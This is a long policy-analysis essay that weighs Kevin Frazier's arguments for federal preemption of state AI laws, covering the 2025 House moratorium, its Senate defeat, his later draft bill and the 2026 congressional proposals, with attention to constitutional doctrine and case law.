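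Frazier and Thierer's advice to write lending rules for automated decision systems in general would not have solved this, since the House text covered those systems by name. The exception for generally applicable laws would not have helped, because it applied only if a state treated these systems the same way as other "models and systems" that perform comparable functions. The definition of an automated decision system covered nearly any computed score or recommendation, so a lender would have few other models or systems to compare. A human loan officer does comparable work, but a court might not accept that a person is a "system". Some duties also can't be written to cover AI and human decisions alike. Colorado's act would have required companies to tell people that an AI system was in use, and there is no equivalent notice for a decision that a person makes unaided.

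### The Tenth Amendment and the Commerce Clause

Gonzalez and colleagues also argued that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government, and states have traditionally used these powers to protect health, safety and welfare. The legislators thought a federal ban on nearly all state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace it, would infringe on them.

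Frazier replied in Governing that the Constitution does delegate this power. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and AI companies sell the same products across the country. His broad reading of that power has strong legal support. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article published by Vanderbilt's law school, cites *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. A power that broad surely covers chatbots with customers in all 50 states. The legislators were also quoting the committee's version, which the House later limited to AI in interstate commerce.

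Frazier's columns before the vote did not address a stronger version of the objection. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. Congress may regulate people and companies and override state laws that interfere, but it may not "commandeer" state legislatures by giving them orders. The moratorium began with the words "no State", so it looked rather like such an order. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* relies partly on *Murphy*, and Hung also treats the limits of Congress's power over state AI laws as unsettled.

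An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that neither a moratorium nor full preemption would violate the rule against commandeering. Its author has no stake in the policy, having called broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. The essay's reading is probably the better one. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as a ban on state action, and the Court in *Murphy* accepted it because in substance it gave airlines a right to set their own fares and routes. A court could say that the moratorium gave AI companies a similar right to operate without AI-specific state rules. But Congress had decided how it wanted the airline market to work and had made no such decision about AI, so Frazier's side could not have been certain of winning.

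Frazier's other legal authority, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), applies the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine by which courts strike down some state laws even though Congress has not acted. Arizona had tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them to California, and the Supreme Court held that this burdened interstate commerce too heavily for the small benefit to Arizona. Congress doesn't need *Pike* when it does act, because it can displace even a state law whose benefits far exceed its burdens.

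*Pike* therefore adds nothing to Congress's power to pass the moratorium, and it gives only limited support for using that power so broadly. A court applying *Pike* weighs one law at a time, so it might strike down a state's costly audit rule and uphold Utah's disclosure rule. The moratorium would have suspended both. If New York's RAISE Act offered "far too few benefits" for its burdens, as Frazier wrote, a developer could have challenged it in court without any action by Congress.

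The history has a similar limitation. It explains why Congress has power over commerce and may step in, but it doesn't show that Congress should suspend laws like Colorado's before deciding what should replace them. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress had no general power over trade. In his National Law Review essay, Frazier quotes James Madison's complaint to Thomas Jefferson that when Massachusetts retaliated against British trade policy, Connecticut declared its own ports free. He also quotes Alexander Hamilton's call in Federalist No. 11 for a "vigorous national government" that foreign countries could not divide against itself. But Connecticut was undercutting its neighbor's trade policy, while a law like Colorado's applies to local and outside companies alike.

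The legislators' claim that Frazier had skirted states' rights "altogether" was unfair. In their Lawfare article, he and Thierer had acknowledged that states have "very real interests" in following local values, and had suggested possible exceptions for the use of algorithms in local policing and education. The House bill, which Frazier went on to defend, contained no such exceptions. A city that limited how its own police used facial recognition software would apparently have been unable to enforce the limit, though it could have argued that managing its own police is not "regulating" AI.

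### States as laboratories

Justice Louis Brandeis popularized the idea of states as laboratories almost a century ago. One state tries a policy, and the others copy it or learn to avoid it. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of Colorado's act, used the phrase when she told Colorado Public Radio that states had to be able to put safeguards on something so potentially dangerous. Six attorneys general argued in a letter of June 23 that fears of a patchwork were overstated because states borrow from one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). Weiser, by contrast, warned of a "patchwork quilt" of costly obligations and gave his own state's law as an example.

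Frazier and Thierer answered in their guide that states could keep experimenting with technology-neutral laws. This would have allowed some useful experiments, such as testing how well a strict fraud statute works against cloned voices. But nobody can find out whether requiring AI disclosure helps consumers, or whether requiring audits of hiring software reduces discrimination, unless at least one state adopts such a requirement.

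Frazier and Thierer also argued that state AI laws have effects far beyond the state. This argument is strong for frontier models, because a lab can hardly train a separate model for each state, so a New York rule about training affects users in Texas who never voted for it. The argument is weaker for laws about how businesses use AI. They wrote that even a city's ban on pricing algorithms could have nationwide consequences, but they didn't explain how, and much ordinary business regulation has some effect on companies elsewhere. Frazier later added that data, energy and talent must flow freely across state borders. The moratorium would have done little about energy or talent, since the state laws that govern power plants and employment contracts mostly don't regulate AI.

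Colorado is a partial example of states acting as policy laboratories. A task force of business, labor and consumer representatives spent months trying to improve the 2024 act but failed to agree, and the legislature later postponed the act. Fu and Phillips-Robins found in a September 2025 Carnegie Endowment study that other states had so far declined to pass anything as sweeping. Because the act had not yet taken effect, those states learned how difficult it is to write such a law, but not whether it reduces discrimination.

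Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, compares the moratorium to an imaginary ban on state regulation of electricity a few years after its invention, which would have left federal officials licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. In reality, cities regulated electricity first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress took charge of interstate wholesale power in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on it. Nobody in the 1880s could have worked out that division of authority. Bullock grants Frazier that premature rules can lock a technology into a bad path, which is a reason to act early. He wants Congress to preempt narrow, well-understood groups of state laws and match them to new federal policies.

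### Waiting for Congress

The attorneys general called it irresponsible to stop the states from acting "while Congress fails to act". Gonzalez and colleagues thought Frazier and Thierer were offering a false choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws, because without the state laws there would be almost no law written for AI. They cited privacy, where Congress had debated a general law for years without passing one. Weiser had asked for such a law in 2019.

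Frazier replied that the lack of a federal AI act was "a feature, not a bug", and described it as a deliberate pause before anyone wrote rules they might regret. He and Thierer had already argued that the framers wanted Congress to lead on interstate commerce even if it was slow to do anything substantive.

It is hard to see the absence of a federal law as deliberate, though. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had introduced several bipartisan AI bills and told Colorado Public Radio it was "well past time" for national standards. Some members of Congress surely preferred to wait, but failing to agree on a law is not the same as deciding against one. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it openly concluded that competition would serve passengers better than regulators would. The moratorium contained no comparable finding, and Frazier and Thierer note in their own guide that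 the text did not state its overall purpose.

Frazier also defended the moratorium as a way to get a federal law, describing it in Reason as an opportunity to build a "coherent national framework" and in Governing as "breathing room" for federal agencies to develop one. This defense is compatible with the view that having no federal act is fine for now, if Congress deliberates first and legislates afterward. But while ten years without an act is acceptable if none is needed yet, a moratorium meant to produce a framework needs something to make Congress write one. The House text had no deadline, no commission and no provision for states to regain their powers early if Congress did nothing.

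The moratorium might even have made a federal law less likely. The legislators quoted a Politico report that OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM were urging Washington to pass national rules in order to rein in state laws. If Congress had suspended those laws without requiring anything of the companies, they would have had less reason to accept federal duties. Frazier could answer that lawmakers bargain badly under pressure, and Polis evidently believed that Congress would use the time well. But Polis wanted a pause of "several years". The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Frazier and Thierer cite as a precedent, initially lasted only three years, so Congress soon had to decide whether to renew it.

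Congress also passed no federal framework in the months after the moratorium failed, which bears out the officials' doubts about how quickly it would act. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress declined to put a similar provision in the annual defense bill. But supporters of preemption began to offer more in return. Bullock had predicted in November 2025 that a new moratorium would have little chance without real federal AI policy attached. By April 2026, the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had each published a plan that dealt with child protection and copyright as well as preemption, according to Waking Up With AI's *The Race to Regulate AI in America* (2026).

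## The Senate vote and Frazier's position since

Senator Blackburn finally brought down the moratorium in the summer of 2025, but by 2026 she was writing her own preemption bill.

### How the moratorium failed

The first obstacle for the House text was the Byrd rule. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) argued that any effect on the federal budget would be incidental to a very large change in regulatory policy. He noted that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against two provisions more closely connected to the budget, a higher federal minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Weil also thought it absurd to treat the ten-year ban as a necessary condition of the Commerce Department's $500 million.

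Cruz got around this objection by rewriting the provision. The ban became a condition on federal broadband money, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. States could have kept enforcing their AI laws only by turning down the money. The parliamentarian let this version stay in the bill.

Cruz still needed votes, so he and Blackburn agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and on copying people's voices, which mattered to Tennessee's musicians. A day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

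The lopsided margin is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after spending June trying to save it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, its supporters probably expected to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, gives an account that fits this explanation in the podcast *A Year That Felt Like a Decade* (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025). He describes a last-second agreement that fell apart when one side backed out. The vote doesn't show that a majority favored preemption either, and Republican leaders failed again when they tried to add it to the defense bill that November.

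### Frazier on the defeat

Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, devoted the first episode of Scaling Laws, *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (2025), to the vote. In the December podcast with Chilson, Frazier blamed "a quick vibe shift" for ending talk of a moratorium on "certain state AI bills". He said this in passing in an introduction, and it explains little. The main objections had not changed since the attorneys general wrote in May, but at the end of June Blackburn walked away from a deal.

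Frazier had described the public mood better shortly before the vote, in a Reason article that Libertarian Guide reposted as *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*. He warned that AI could lose public support, as nuclear power did in the 1970s. Only 17 percent of Americans in a Pew poll expected AI to be good for the country over the next two decades. Frazier partly blamed the developers, whose products mostly helped companies cut costs while residents of places like New Braunfels, Texas, lived beside the power plants and data centers.

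If distrust is that dangerous to AI, some state laws might help the industry. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who has proposed far-reaching AI legislation, argued in the December podcast that people want to know a product has been tested before they use it. Frazier could answer that general consumer protection law already provides that assurance, but the poll suggests that most people don't feel it.

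In the same conversation, Rozenshtein was sympathetic to the idea that Congress had passed no general AI law because it was content with the status quo, which is close to Frazier calling the missing law "a feature, not a bug". But Rozenshtein noted that Congress had not decided that state laws were bad enough to preempt, either. This is awkward for Frazier, because anyone who treats the lack of a federal AI law as a choice should treat the moratorium's failure as one too.

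### Development for Congress, use for the states

After the vote, Frazier began to argue that Congress should govern how companies develop frontier models and states should govern how people use AI within their borders. He set out this position in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, basing it on principles he traced to the framers of the Constitution.

He began with matters that affect the economic and political stability of the whole country, which he thinks belong to the federal government alone. His example was biological weapons. Frazier told the subcommittee that AI has made them easier to build and that defenses have not kept pace. He added that congressional inaction on such a problem cannot entitle the states to step in.

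That last claim goes too far, because federal and state powers over commerce overlap. Within the limits of the dormant Commerce Clause, states may generally regulate, as they did with electricity, until Congress displaces their laws. Under Frazier's rule, developers would also have no AI-specific legal duty to guard against the bioweapons danger he describes until Congress created one.

Frazier next argued that the states are equals. In 1787 Virginia had about a fifth of the nation's population but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. By the same reasoning, the size of California's economy, the fourth largest in the world, should not allow it to set rules for Texans. He compared large states today to New York, which under the Articles of Confederation charged fees to ships passing through its waters.

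The comparison captures a real problem, since developers can't easily give up California's customers. But the cases he cites for "equal sovereignty", including *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), are about limits on Congress's power to treat states differently, not about the effects of one state's laws on its neighbors. New York's shipping fees also raised money from outsiders, whereas a safety law applies equally to in-state and out-of-state developers.

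The remaining argument was about consent. If California's rules change a model that everyone uses, people in Montana are affected by legislators they can't vote out. Frazier conceded that California's car emissions rules already have this effect, but he called AI "distinct" because delaying it would deny people an unusually important technology. That raises the stakes but doesn't make the lack of consent any worse. The consent argument is a good reason for Congress, which Montanans do elect, to write national rules, but it doesn't support blocking state rules until Congress acts.

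### Pig pens and training runs

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* was an obstacle to these arguments. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in cramped stalls, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so pork producers complained that California was regulating farms in places like Iowa, but the Court ruled against them.

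Frazier thinks AI is different because a developer trains a leading model once, over several months and at enormous expense, then offers it everywhere. A farmer, by contrast, can build roomier pens for only the pigs bound for California. Frazier told the subcommittee that "whereas a pig is a pig", a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from one trained to satisfy another. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, a version of the testimony for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, he says that training a second model for the Bay Area would be a billion-dollar undertaking.

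The contrast accurately describes farming and AI, but it supports Frazier's legal argument less than he suggests. The pork producers made two separate arguments. One was that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law that in practice controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the majority observed that a great many ordinary state laws influence conduct elsewhere. This part of the decision matters most to Frazier's claim that a state's authority ends at its border, and it didn't depend on whether farmers could divide their herds.

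The producers also argued that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily under *Pike*, and separate herds did come up there. Four justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden, because producers could give all their pigs more space, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. An AI developer can't cheaply maintain a separate model for California, but it could still train one model to the strictest standard or leave the California market. The producers had alleged that separating the meat was impractical, which makes them more like AI developers than Frazier allows.

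Even so, developers have some hope under *Ross*. The other five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The challenge failed partly because one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, did not think a court could weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits. A developer that proved a state was forcing it to retrain a billion-dollar model could have a stronger case than the pork producers. It would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the law's benefits, which would be hard if the law was meant to prevent mass deaths.

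In a February 2026 article on the R Street Institute's website, Frazier and Thierer offered another precedent, *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa ban on 65-foot trucks. The ban would have forced trucking companies to go around the state or change vehicles at its border. This case suits their argument better because it concerns a national network that one state can obstruct. But under *Ross*, cases about trucks and trains are a small, separate group, so a court would have to accept that an AI model is more like a highway than a product before applying *Kassel*.

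Most state laws on frontier models don't tell developers how to train their models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could train one model, publish its safety framework and send incident reports to officials in all three states. An outside audit wouldn't require a second training run either, unless the state banned the release of models that failed. New York's original RAISE Act included roughly that kind of ban, but the final law omits it.

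Frazier and Thierer compare a small change in training to using salt instead of sugar in cookies. The comparison works for a law that dictates what goes into the training data, but a disclosure law is more like a label on the package. Developers can also change a model's behavior after training, by adding filters or changing its instructions for users in one state. Even strict training rules would not require the 50 separate runs that Frazier says no lab can afford, because one model could comply with every state's rules unless they contradicted each other.

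### Frazier's own bill

Five days after testifying, Frazier (2025) published a complete draft bill, the UNITE-AI Act, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*. The bill would stop states for three years from regulating "AI innovation", meaning the design, training and general release of AI systems. States could still regulate how AI is used, including through AI-specific laws such as disclosure rules for deepfakes in political advertisements.

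Frazier's draft is much narrower than the moratorium. The House text would have blocked Arizona's civil fines for election deepfakes and probably Illinois's rule on discriminatory hiring software, but the draft would probably allow both. The draft also addresses the complaint that a pause would give Congress no reason to act. A commission that included state representatives would start work at least six months before the three-year pause ended and advise Congress on what to do next.

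A state that wanted to regulate development during the pause could apply for a waiver from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The law would have to expire within 18 months, and the state would have to collect data on its effects. This process fits the idea of states as laboratories, and Frazier compares it to federal oversight of drug trials. But the state would also have to show that developers could confine any changes the law forced in development to that state, and according to the draft's findings, nobody can confine the training of a model to one state. A rule about training could therefore hardly ever qualify, though a reporting requirement might.

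Frazier's draft is harsher than the House text in one respect. States could have enforced their old laws again after ten years under the House text, but under Frazier's draft a suspended law would stay unenforceable until legislators passed legislation to revive it. People and companies from other states could also sue to block a state law, sometimes in their home federal court, and collect their legal fees if they won.

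The draft would impose no safety duties on developers. It gives CAISI no power to regulate development beyond running the waiver program, so frontier models would have no AI-specific rules for up to three years, except any that CAISI allowed a state to try.

### The executive order and the wider line

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened some states' federal broadband funds, and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. In *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*, Frazier defended the order as a statement of his own position. He wrote that states may set speed limits and license drivers but may not interfere with the design of the engine.

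Frazier was right that the task force has no new legal powers, because the government could always challenge unconstitutional state laws. He also wrote that the order leaves states free to regulate matters such as child safety, but its exceptions for those subjects limit only the law that officials were to propose to Congress, not the task force. He didn't discuss the threat to broadband funds, which revived the method Cruz had tried in June.

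More importantly, Frazier changed where he drew the line between state and federal authority. In September he had told Congress that states could write "deployment rules tailored to local concerns". In December he defined AI development as "the training, evaluation, and deployment" of models, which puts deployment on the federal side. He may have meant a business's use of a model in September and a developer's release of one in December. But his example of a state tampering with the engine was Colorado, whose 2024 act also regulates the lenders and employers who use AI, who are the drivers in his analogy.

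Frazier and Thierer continued in this direction in their February 2026 article, writing that Congress should limit state efforts to regulate "the development of AI systems and applications" through audits and impact assessments. The wording still refers to development, but it covers applications as well as frontier models, and states often require audits and assessments for a particular use, such as screening job applicants. If such a requirement counts as regulating development, the proposal would take away some of the power that the September draft left to the states. States could still sue under general civil rights law after someone had been harmed.

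On frontier models, though, the article is more constructive than anything Frazier wrote before the Senate vote. It calls the final New York and California laws more moderate than earlier versions and says Congress could "easily federalize those standards" by letting CAISI issue similar guidelines. In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer had said the content of any federal rules mattered less than preemption. Now they were suggesting specific rules, although the guidelines would be voluntary unless Congress made them mandatory.

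Frazier's later position narrows the 2025 case, but not consistently. The September version drops the moratorium's ban on most laws about use, and the wording from December and February could restore part of that ban. His testimony doesn't mention the moratorium, so he did not tell the subcommittee whether he still thought the House had been right to make it so broad.

### Frazier and Congress in 2026

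Frazier predicted in January that states would pass a flood of AI laws with different definitions and standards, prompting federal action, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. That month he also proposed a hotline to help attorneys general learn of AI harms. In February he argued in National Review that AI laws should contain a "kill switch" so that legislators could respond as the technology changed. The articles the school lists for April and May cover other subjects, including data privacy, jobs and cooperation with China.

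By August he was writing with more urgency about the risks of frontier models. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper on whether the Constitution would allow an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Frazier writes that present safeguards don't adequately control risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and models escaping their test environments, and that existing government systems are not suited to detecting them. This strengthens his case for federal rules, but it also makes it harder to defend pausing state laws without federal rules in place, as he had supported 15 months earlier.

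Congress has moved in a similar direction. In March the White House asked it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors preemption, welcomed the turn to Congress because lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time. On June 4 Representative Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from regulating model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

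| Proposal | Length of pause | State laws it would block | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | 10 years | Most AI-specific laws, on both development and use | None |
| Frazier's draft, September 2025 | 3 years | Laws on designing, training and releasing AI systems | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Address and disclose catastrophic risks |

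The pause in the 2026 draft is as long as the one in Frazier's and has a similar target, but the 2026 draft also includes the federal duties that his lacked. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and Congress had passed no other general preemption of state AI laws. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that a fight over preemption could derail the bipartisan bills on frontier AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more willing to regulate AI development in September but saw no quick path to a law. On December 2, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated preemption at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

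A dispute in Florida shows why a line between AI development and use may not settle which state actions are allowed, even if Congress adopts it. Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). Few state actions could interfere more with national AI development. Yet an attorney general could seek such an order under a general consumer protection law, and Frazier has consistently said that states should remain free to enforce such laws.
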